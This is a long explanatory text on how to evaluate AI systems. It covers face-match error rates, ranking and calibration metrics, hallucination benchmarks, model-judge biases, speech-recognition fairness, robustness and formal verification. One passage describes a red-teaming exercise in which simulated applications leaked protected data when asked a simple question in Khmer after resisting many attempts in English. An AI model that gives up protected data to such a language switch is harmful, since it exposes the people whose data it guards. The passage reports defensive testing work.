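Face recognition shows how the same underlying decision can carry very different risks. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as a match. At the border gate, the system compares each traveller with one passport photograph. If the false match rate is 1 in 10,000, the gate opens for about one impostor in every 10,000. (In the earlier terms, its sensitivity is 99.99%.)

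Now suppose the police use the same model to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of a million faces. Each comparison with the wrong person is another chance of a false match, so

expected number of false candidates = number of faces × false match rate = 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100.

If a face recognition system has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, searching a database of a million faces returns about 100 wrong people, whether or not the person being searched for is in it. If the person is there and the system finds them, they are one of about 101 candidates. The chance of at least one false candidate in a database of N faces is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ, which is 63% for 10,000 faces and practically 100% for a million.

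The police would need a false match rate of one in a million to expect only one false candidate per search. They could demand a closer match, but the system would then miss more people who are in the database. An assessor of a search system should therefore run whole searches, some for people in the database and some for people who are not, and report how often the system misses a person who is there and how often it returns anybody when the person is absent.

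The multiplication assumes that every comparison is equally likely to produce a false match, but a real database may contain the person's siblings, who are more likely to be mistaken for them. Similarly, if the testers measured the gate's false match rate on random pairs of strangers, that rate could greatly understate the risk from an impostor who has picked a lookalike's passport.

### Ranked lists

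Instead of returning every face above a threshold, a search system can sort the candidates and show the best twenty. Web search engines and tools that look up medical records also produce ranked lists. A common metric is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, or 0 if the list contains none. Assessors average it over Q searches:

mean reciprocal rank = (1/Q) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rankQ).

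If the right result comes first, second and tenth in three searches, the mean is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or 0.53.

Mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the right result's position, can hide a large practical difference. Suppose one system ranks the right person first in half of all searches and leaves them off the list in the other half. A second system always ranks the right person second. Both score 0.5. An investigator who looks at the first five candidates will find the right person every time with the second system, but only half the time with the first. A voice assistant that reads out one result would be right half the time with the first system and never with the second. Assessors can avoid this problem by finding out how many results people look at and measuring how often the right one is among them.

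Reciprocal rank also ignores everything after the first correct result. A doctor searching a patient's record for past drug reactions needs to find all of them. A tool that ranks one reaction first and leaves out the other four gets a perfect score of 1, although its sensitivity is only 20%.

Reciprocal rank is least informative when no correct result exists, because it is then 0 whether the system returns an empty list or puts an innocent person at the top. How often investigators would treat that person as a suspect depends on the investigators as well as the software, so measuring it requires a trial with investigators. Steinmetz and colleagues apply the same idea in their four-level scale for how well a system's trustworthiness has been established. A system reaches the top level for performance only if someone has measured how well its users do their own task with it.

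### Probabilities

A tool that gives a patient a 30% risk of deteriorating cannot be plainly wrong about that one patient. Assessors need many predictions to check the tool's calibration. They usually sort the predictions into bands and calculate

expected calibration error = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |average prediction in band b − share of events in band b|,

where nᵦ is the number of predictions in the band and N is the total.

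A well-calibrated tool is not necessarily useful. Suppose 10 of the 100 patients on a ward will deteriorate. Tool A assigns every patient a 10% risk. Tool B assigns a 45% risk to 20 patients, of whom 9 deteriorate, and a 1.25% risk to the other 80, of whom 1 deteriorates. Both tools have a calibration error of zero, but only Tool B helps a nurse decide whom to watch.

The Brier score can tell them apart. It is the average squared difference between the prediction p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

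Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better. Tool A scores 0.090 and Tool B 0.059. When patients fall into groups with identical predictions, as they do here, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = squared calibration error + base rate × (1 − base rate) − separation.

Separation is how much the event rate varies between the groups. Neither tool has any calibration error and both have the same base rate, so the whole difference comes from Tool B's separation of 0.031.

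Rare events make the Brier score misleading. If one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous reaction, a tool that always predicts 0% scores 0.001, which looks excellent. Assessors can compare this score with that of a tool that always predicts the base rate, which scores almost the same here. They can also use logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the tool gave to what happened. This penalty is infinite when an event occurs that the tool gave a 0% chance.

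A tool can have a good average score and still be inaccurate at the risk levels where its predictions affect decisions. Suppose staff consider a missed deterioration nine times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. For a patient with risk p, the expected harm is 9p from doing nothing and 1 − p from intervening, so staff should intervene when p is above 10%. On this ward, a tool that confuses risks of 5% and 15% would do more harm than one that confuses 60% and 80%, even if its Brier score were better, because its errors would change whether staff intervene.

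### Guessing and declining to answer

A system that answers questions can also say that it does not know, but many tests discourage this. *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under such marking, guessing is always the better strategy because a guess might earn a point.

When a model can decline to answer, accuracy, the usual metric, doesn't show how often the model is wrong. OpenAI's web article "Why language models hallucinate" compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of the questions correctly compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and declined 52%.

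A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). An assessor who wants answers only when the model is more than t confident should therefore set

k = t/(1 − t).

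The penalty is 1 for a confidence of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 75%, which does not fit their own formula.)

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert knowledge from Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Models work from memory, without search or other tools, and are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. When a question asks for the energy content of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as declining.

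The test also produces a "hallucination rate", which people can easily misread. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page on the current version, the formula is

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + declined).

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave an incorrect answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the rest. The figure does not mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

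The table below compares four other models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the figures for the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5, and the page on the current version gives those for Claude Fable 5.2. The missing figures can be calculated from these. For example, Opus had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so its percentage of correct answers, c, satisfies c − 0.5(100 − c) = 48, which makes c about 65.3. The last two columns apply larger penalties to the same answers.

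| Model | Correct, % of all questions | Incorrect, % of all questions | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3 | 17.3 | 50% | 48 | 13 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 11% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

With no penalty or a penalty of 1, Fable is the best of the four. At a penalty of 3, Fable and Carbon are too close to rank, given the rounding. At a penalty of 9, Argon is best, although it gives the fewest correct answers. A person brainstorming quiz questions might choose Fable, while a pharmacist who will act on an answer without checking it might prefer Argon.

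Fable also has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers in total. It answers more questions correctly, so fewer remain that it could get wrong. For the same reason, a model's hallucination rate can rise when a developer improves its knowledge. A user who has just received an answer needs an error rate with another denominator, the number of answers given. Excluding partial answers, about 13% of Fable's answers were wrong (12 out of 91), compared with 7% of Carbon's and 4% of Argon's.

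The last two columns are probably too harsh on the models that guess, because nobody told them about the larger penalties. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the required confidence in the question itself, so that the model can adjust to it. Assessors can then repeat the test at several confidence levels and check whether the model declines more questions as the penalty rises. This also lets them examine calibration when a company provides only text, without probabilities. The model's settings also affect the results. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort.

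A metric can reward caution too much. In the original 2025 test, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's overall index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the same model would get a third of the marks available for this test. The questions are deliberately difficult, and the models had no search tool, so the test's percentages don't estimate how often a finished product misleads its users. A wrong date in a history quiz also counts the same as a wrong drug dose.

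### Comparing free text with a reference answer

Short factual answers are easy to mark because each question has one correct answer. A summary or a letter has many acceptable versions. The cheapest approach is still to compare the output with a reference text written in advance. One family of metrics, ROUGE, counts shared words or phrases. In its simplest form,

ROUGE-1 recall = number of reference words that also appear in the output ÷ number of words in the reference.

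Suppose a summary is scored by word overlap with the reference "The patient is not allergic to penicillin". The output "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains six of the seven words and scores 86%, while "No penicillin allergy" contains one and scores 14%. The dangerous sentence scores far higher because the metric gives "not" the same weight as "the". Word overlap can reveal that a summariser's output has become completely different from before, but not that a summary is safe to use.

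If the output is computer code, assessors can run it against a set of tests. This removes most of the need for judgement about whether the code works, though the tests cover only the situations their writers thought of. For the FrontierCode benchmark, Artificial Analysis combine tests with a written list of criteria and a model judge, because the aim is to assess whether the software's maintainers would accept the change.

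### Human graders and model judges

For most other text, someone has to read it. Human experts can notice a misleading emphasis or a missing warning that no reference text anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Assessors should therefore have at least two people grade some of the same outputs. They should also avoid reporting raw agreement alone. If an expert rejects 10 summaries out of 100, a second grader who approves everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time without having caught one bad summary. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

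κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Here both the observed and the expected agreement are 90%, so kappa is 0.

Graders can score each output separately or choose the better of two. Choosing is often easier, and assessors can turn many such choices into an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual scale, a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). These ratings are relative, so the winner may still be unfit for use. They can also mix substance with style, which hides differences between the two. On a test of office work, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Carbon had a combined gain of 126 points over Argon, but gained 293 for presentation and 120 for the quality of its analysis. If the usual scale applies, Carbon would win about 84% of comparisons on presentation and 67% on analysis.

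Model judges can grade thousands of outputs in the time an expert needs for a few, but how well they agree with people depends on the task. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate judges with manual grading and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with people more closely than the others, including OpenAI's GPT-5. That is reassuring for short answers that can be checked against a reference, but those are about the easiest outputs to judge, and the evidence for harder judgements is more mixed. GPT-4o's ratings in Zhou and colleagues' study correlated well with people's, but correlation doesn't detect constant errors. A judge that marks everything exactly one grade higher than an expert does still correlates perfectly with that expert. Exact agreement can be much lower, as it was in Romero and colleagues' checks of their propensity questions. Both comparisons concerned test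 questions rather than a system's answers, and Arif and colleagues compared their judge only with other models, so none of the three studies shows how well a judge would agree with a doctor about a summary.

Carro and colleagues warn that model judges can show self-preference, in which a judge favours output from its own model family, and position bias, in which the order of two outputs affects the choice. Kalai and colleagues add that model judges sometimes mark confident wrong answers as correct. They suspect that on one benchmark that uses grades from 1 to 10, an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up information.

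Such biases can change a ranking. Suppose two systems each produce good answers 80% of the time, and a judge approves 95% of good answers from both. It also approves 20% of the first system's bad answers but 50% of the second's, which sound more assured. The first system appears to be good 80% of the time and the second 86%. If experts grade a random sample of each system's answers, the assessor can estimate these error rates and undo the damage:

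true share of good answers = (share approved − approval rate for bad answers) ÷ (approval rate for good answers − approval rate for bad answers).

For the second system, this is (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50), or 80%. The correction works only if the sample resembles the rest of the answers, and it needs new expert grades for each system.

Other remedies are cheaper. Assessors can choose a judge from a different model family, and they can show it each pair of outputs in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. They can also take a majority vote of several judges. If three judges each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, so a panel can't replace experts.

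A rubric, or written list of criteria, makes a judge's task more specific, but the rule for combining the results matters as much as the list. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents, Artificial Analysis gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. If a system had a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria, it would meet 95% of the criteria on average but pass only 36% of the tasks.

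A rubric covers only what its writers expected, so an answer can meet every item and still contain something false. In a benchmark of legal work by Artificial Analysis, a panel of three judges therefore grades each document by its criteria and also checks it against the source documents. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material fabrication receives no credit.

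## How does the form of the data change the metrics?

A hospital tool that summarises recorded consultations needs a metric for transcription as well as one for summaries. If it transcribes a dosage incorrectly, even a perfect summary of the transcript will be wrong. A tool that summarises typed reports has no transcription step, so it can get a dosage wrong only by writing a bad summary.

The form of the data also affects tests of robustness, fairness and privacy. Typical difficulties include the following.

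| Form of data | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Outdated entries look like correct ones | A "small change" differs from column to column | Other columns can stand in for race or sex | Combinations of ordinary facts identify people |
| Text | Many wordings are acceptable | One word can reverse the meaning | Results differ between languages | Personal details can appear anywhere |
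| Speech | Counting words hides serious errors | Different noises do different damage | Accents and speech disorders affect errors | The voice itself can identify the speaker |
| Images and video | Neighbouring video frames are near copies | Realistic changes can alter every pixel | Errors vary with age, sex and origin | Faces identify people, including bystanders |
| Sensor readings | Several misses in a row matter more than scattered ones | Sensors drift, freeze or fail | A sensor may suit some bodies better than others | Movements reveal homes and habits |
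| Mixtures | The output can fit one input and contradict another | One fault can affect several inputs | A gap may come from only one input | Harmless records can identify someone once combined |

### Tables and sensor readings

COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants, works from a table of facts about each person. Chouldechova could compare its errors by race because the data included each defendant's race. Deleting that column would stop assessors from comparing errors by race, and it would not make a tool fair, since other columns, such as postcode, can contain much of the same information.

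Robustness tests on tabular data need someone who understands the columns. Raising a defendant's age from 40 to 41 is a small change, but raising past convictions from 0 to 1 is a large one, so a single limit on the size of a change doesn't suit every column.

A table can identify people even after their names are removed. Suppose a hospital in a town of 50,000 people publishes each patient's diagnosis, date of birth and sex. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,400 combinations. If the residents were spread evenly over these, a patient would have a (1 − 1/58,400)⁴⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 42%, chance of being the only person in town with their combination. A neighbour who knew such a patient's date of birth could look up the diagnosis. A common privacy metric is therefore the smallest number of people who share any one combination in the table.

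Sensor readings arrive in sequence, so the timing of errors matters. Suppose a driverless taxi takes ten readings a second, a pedestrian is in view for five seconds, and two detectors each miss 10 of the 50 readings. The first misses every fifth reading and detects the pedestrian again at the next one. The second misses ten in a row, and at 50 km/h the taxi travels about 14 metres in that time. Both have a sensitivity of 80%, so the assessor should also report the longest run of missed readings to distinguish them.

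Neighbouring readings are also nearly identical, so a model trained on some and tested on others can score well by recognising near copies. The test data should come from different days, vehicles or patients than the training data. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) applies the same rule to speech by keeping all segments of a recording on the same side of the split, because a single call can supply a dozen of them.

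### Word error rate

The usual metric for speech recognition is

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken.

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. Software lines up the transcript with a correct text and finds the fewest such errors that account for the differences. Extra words can push the word error rate above 100%.

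If a doctor dictates a 200-word note and the software writes "fifty milligrams" instead of "fifteen milligrams", the word error rate is only 0.5%, although the written dose is more than three times the dictated one. If the software gets the dose right but leaves out ten "ums", the rate is 5%.

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well word error rate tracks harm. Two clinicians judged whether 298 transcription errors in patients' remarks would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate was only weakly related to their judgements, and metrics designed to compare meaning did better but were still unreliable. The team then tuned a model judge on the clinicians' labels. In 50 test cases, the judge matched the clinicians' agreed label 90% of the time, while their individual first judgements matched it 94% and 80% of the time. The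 result is encouraging for this narrow task, but 50 cases is a small sample.

Errors in a transcript can also spread to whatever another model writes from it. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) transcribed 272 simulated consultations with one model and had a second model write clinical notes from the transcripts. Mild background noise raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points, from 16.5% to 17.3%, but roughly doubled the share of unsafe notes from 13.6%. In one example, the distance a patient could climb before feeling breathless changed from three or four flights of stairs to three or four steps. A model judged which notes were unsafe, so the exact shares are uncertain, but it graded the clean and noisy versions by the same rules.

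Two systems with nearly the same word error rate in one condition can differ greatly in another. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti et al., 2026) tested eleven live dictation systems. In a quiet room, Zoom's system had a word error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had one of 7.3%. On whispered speech, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, mainly because Zoom's system left out 28% of the words. These figures come from one speaker and 16 whispered messages. But on recordings of 107 other speakers, Zoom's system was again among four that left out between 7% and 31% of whispered words, while six others left out under 2%.

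The software around the model also affects its measured error rate. In one test, putting a filter that discards apparent silence in front of Whisper, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI, raised the word error rate on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%.

The result also depends on what counts as the correct text. Mansoor and colleagues mostly compared transcripts with the message the speaker meant to send. By that standard, a setting that removes fillers and false starts cut the error rate of ElevenLabs' system from 12.8% to 5.1%. The same setting could be a defect for a court transcript, which may need to include every hesitation.

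### Invented speech

Word error rate is undefined for a silent recording because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore treats any text produced from audio without speech as invented.

Zolkepli ran a large version of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. It wrote words for 62% of the silent clips, 97% of the music clips and 90% of the clips of other sounds. A Malay version, whose developers had added audio without speech to its training data, did so for only 17%, 31% and 9%. But it recovered only 41% of short phrases that were in the audio, compared with 70% for the large version. A recogniser that never wrote anything would get a perfect score on silence, so assessors have to test silence and speech together. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that four recognisers other than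 Whisper also wrote text for between 25% and 36% of files containing only noise.

Transcripts of real conversations also contain invented passages. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder, through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for people who paused longer, a symptom of aphasia, so an average over all speakers would understate the risk to people with aphasia.

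### Differences between speakers

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognition systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026). The best current systems make far fewer errors, but gaps remain. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine models on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not explain the results. All nine models had their highest error rate on Black speakers.

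The size of the gap in error rates between groups depends on how assessors measure it. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recent model, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, a ratio of 3. Wav2Vec2, an older model, had a ratio of only 1.6 between its worst-served and best-served groups, but its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%. A buyer who looked only at the ratio would choose Wav2Vec2, even though it serves everyone worse. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside the ratio.

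Gaps in error rates between groups also vary by product. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial systems on speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the US. On average, the error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. IBM's system would have looked fair in a test of only those two groups, because its error rate was 21% for both, but its rate for ChicanX speakers (people of Mexican descent) was 35%.

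The kind of error can also differ between groups. Ginjala and colleagues found that the large version of Whisper added almost one extra word for every ten spoken in Indian-accented English, compared with about one in a hundred for US accents. The model turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". Fluent invented text like this is often harder to notice than a garbled word.

### Why robustness scores do not carry over

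A basic robustness test changes an input in a way that should not affect the right answer, then checks whether the system still gives it. With an image, assessors can limit the size of the change numerically. Each pixel in a greyscale image has a brightness from 0 to 255, and the limit might be

|new brightness − old brightness| ≤ 2 for every pixel.

When an image's pixels may change only within a small limit, people hardly notice the change, and a stop sign is still a stop sign. Assessors can use software to search for the most damaging change within that limit. For some models, they can prove that no allowed change alters the output.

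Text has no equivalent limit. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as with the missing "not" in the penicillin example, while a sentence with almost none of the same words can mean the same thing. Assessors therefore have to reword the text themselves and check that each version keeps the original meaning.

A robustness score of 95% means different things for images and text. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions within the limit above, because each pixel can take five values. If an assessor proves that 95% of images are safe from such changes, the proof covers every version of those images. A text score of 95% may cover only ten rewordings of each question, and an eleventh could still fail. But the image score does not cover many realistic changes, such as turning a sign slightly or putting a sticker on it, which change many pixels by more than 2.

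The level of noise relative to speech is a poor guide to how hard the speech is to transcribe. Jiang and colleagues mixed two kinds of noise into consultation audio at the same relative level. The word error rate was 20.6% with sounds from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and 54.7% with other people's voices. A supplier who reports robustness "at 5 decibels" should therefore also state which kind of noise was used.

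Noise can change fairness results too. With clean audio, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate for the worst-served accent was 1.8 times that for the best-served. Ginjala and colleagues found that moderate noise raised this ratio to 3.0. A hospital that plans to use speech recognition on a busy ward should compare error rates across accents in ward noise as well as in a quiet room.

### Faces and image quality

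A border gate can reject an honest traveller (a false rejection) or accept an impostor (a false match), and the two errors have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on its continuing face recognition tests, explains that false rejections depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Better cameras and lighting can reduce the resulting gaps between groups. False match rates vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent. One possible cause is that the developers trained the model on too few faces from some groups.

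The differences are still large. In *Face Recognition*, a June presentation of NIST results, Grother (2026) showed that one algorithm's false match rate for two men aged 20 to 35 from the same region ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on where they were born. In 100,000 attempts by impostors using the passport of such a man, the gate would open about 4 times at the lowest rate and 65 times at the highest. The algorithm's nominal overall rate at the same setting was about 1 in 33,000, so a vendor could advertise a figure that understated the risk in both cases. NIST compares people of the same sex, age group and region, which is a harder test than comparing random strangers.

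The gap matters more when police search a database, because each search makes many comparisons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to mistaken face matches by March 2026.

Poor images can cause false matches as well as false rejections. Grother showed that two tiny, low-resolution photographs of different people can receive a high similarity score, and that both error rates rise as faces turn away from the camera. A system can refuse to process bad images, but assessors should count the refusals. For example, a gate might turn away 10 of 100 honest travellers because of poor photographs and accept 89 of the other 90. Its supplier might report a success rate of 99%, but only 89% of the travellers got through.

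Accuracy also depends on age. In results that Grother presented, a Clearview AI search algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when their stored photograph dated from their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later. Accuracy was highest for people aged 30 to 60. Some algorithms did much better, so a buyer should ask for results by age for the exact version on offer. Gaps can shrink as algorithms improve. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported falling demographic differences among the newest algorithms for a related task, estimating age from faces.

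Good face recognition also makes photographs hard to anonymise, because deleting the names gives little protection if someone can search for the faces elsewhere. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people. Search algorithms ranked it first when given other pictures of him, including one in sunglasses and one from 2019.

### Tests in English and use in other languages

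A good result in English may not hold in other languages. Zolkepli compared the large version of Whisper with a Malay version and found that both had a word error rate of 3.5% on a standard English test. But on a typical language in a test of 58 languages, the Malay version made more than one error per character, while the original made 0.075. Counting characters avoids the problem that some languages do not put spaces between words.

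Safeguards can weaken in the same way. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, ran an exercise in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to make simulated applications reveal protected data, using English and regional languages. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports, as an initial observation, that the applications tended to leak data sooner in languages for which their developers had not tuned them. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get the data from an application in English, but the same application revealed it immediately in response to a simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia.

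This is only one case, and if the participant tried English first, the practice may have helped. But one confirmed leak shows that the English test could not support a claim about Khmer. IMDA suggests that models trained on less text in a language may fail to recognise that different phrases refer to the same protected information. It also found that an application given the same prompt could protect its data on one attempt and reveal it on another, so assessors should repeat each test.

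An average over languages can hide a weakness in one of them. If an application resists 99% of attempts in English and 60% in Khmer, and 95% of the test prompts are in English and the rest in Khmer, its overall score is 97%. Assessors should report each language separately and have fluent speakers write or check the prompts, since a literal translation may not resemble what real users type.

People also mix languages, which testing each language separately does not cover. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in two languages and found that three systems set to English lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to between 33% and 46%.

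### Mixed data

Testing programmes often test each form of data separately. NIST has long run different evaluations for speech, text, images and fingerprints, and NIST (2026) has launched a programme to which it plans to add tests by data set, task and form of data. Separate tests make sense because the metrics differ, but many products combine several forms of data.

One common metric for such systems scores answers to questions about images. Ten people answer each question, and the system's credit is

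min(1, number of people who gave the same answer ÷ 3).

If five people call a coat blue and three call it green, either answer gets full credit. This is reasonable when a picture is ambiguous, but it would be a poor way to score answers about whether a scan shows a tumour.

Systems that describe pictures can mention things that are not there. A model that has learned from captions that kitchens usually contain fridges may add a fridge to its description of a kitchen without one. Assessors can calculate the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the picture. If a description names five objects and one is absent, the rate is 20%. A system could lower this rate by naming only the most obvious object, so assessors should also count the important objects it leaves out. Alternatively, they can ask the system whether particular objects are present. If half the questions concern absent objects,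 a system that always answers "yes" has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%. The test is better if the absent objects are ones that usually appear in such a scene, such as a fridge in a kitchen rather than a giraffe.

Raza and colleagues include tests that remove either the image or the text, which can show whether a system uses both. If a system answers 75% of questions correctly with the picture and 70% without it, it probably inferred most of the answers from the wording of the questions. The framework also tests systems on images containing misleading writing, which a system may follow instead of what the picture shows.

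Assessors have to test inputs together, because even thorough tests of each input alone can miss failures that arise only from the combination. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a poisonous mushroom and asks how to cook it. Neither the photograph nor the question is dangerous alone. In an image test, the system correctly identifies the mushroom as poisonous, and in a text test, it gives sensible instructions for cooking mushrooms. When it receives both inputs, however, it might give the same instructions for the poisonous mushroom.

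Testing 20 kinds of picture and 20 kinds of question separately takes 40 tests, but testing every combination takes 400. Assessors can start with pairs in which one input changes the meaning of the other or the two conflict, such as a scan labelled "left knee" with a report about the right knee.

Separate tests of a system's sensors don't show how often the sensors fail together. Suppose a taxi's camera and laser scanner each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. But if heavy rain affects both, and the scanner misses half of the pedestrians that the camera misses, this happens once in 200 cases. Separate tests would give 1% for each sensor in both cases, so the assessor has to run the sensors together in the rain.

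## How does the way a system was built change what can be tested?

A border gate contains both code that a programmer wrote to open the door and a face-matching model that got its behaviour from training. Every line of the door code has an exact meaning, so assessors can sometimes prove how it will behave for every possible input. They usually have to estimate the model's error rates from a sample, because nobody can read its parameters and tell which faces it will confuse.

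### Proofs about hand-written software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. A proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. If one input in 100,000 crashes a program, a test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

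Proofs used to be too laborious for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to write proofs about 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. They began with fuzz tests, which feed a library vast numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks in 239 test programs, for any input under 64 MB. Fuzzing could never try every such input, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

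Readers can rely on these proofs without trusting Claude, because a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, accepts a proof only if every step follows. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a language model can make any number of mistakes while it searches for a proof, and as long as the checker works properly, it will reject them.

A proof covers only the properties in its specification, and only under certain assumptions. Anthropic's proofs assume that each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They also don't show that the libraries produce correct results, so an image library that turned every photograph black could still pass verification.

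A proof checker cannot detect a mistake in the specification itself. Suppose a specification requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, but the writer forgot to require that the list contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. Specialists make such mistakes too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries.

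Proven code also runs on top of other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. As quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code, but the author found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the software that programs written in the language Lean need to run.

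### Proofs about neural networks

A trained model is also a program, and assessors can prove some things about small models. A common method is to calculate with ranges instead of single values. Suppose one unit in a network calculates 2a − b, where a can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The software passes this range to the next layer, and so on to the output. If a model classifies road signs and its lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other sign, no change to the image within the starting ranges can alter the answer.

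The calculated ranges are often much wider than the true ones. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the method subtracts the range of x from itself and gets −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. But splitting every input's range in half produces 2⁵, or 32, combinations for a network with 5 inputs, and for an image classifier with 150,528 inputs the number of combinations has more than 45,000 digits. Verification tools use much more efficient splits, but large networks remain much harder to verify than small ones.

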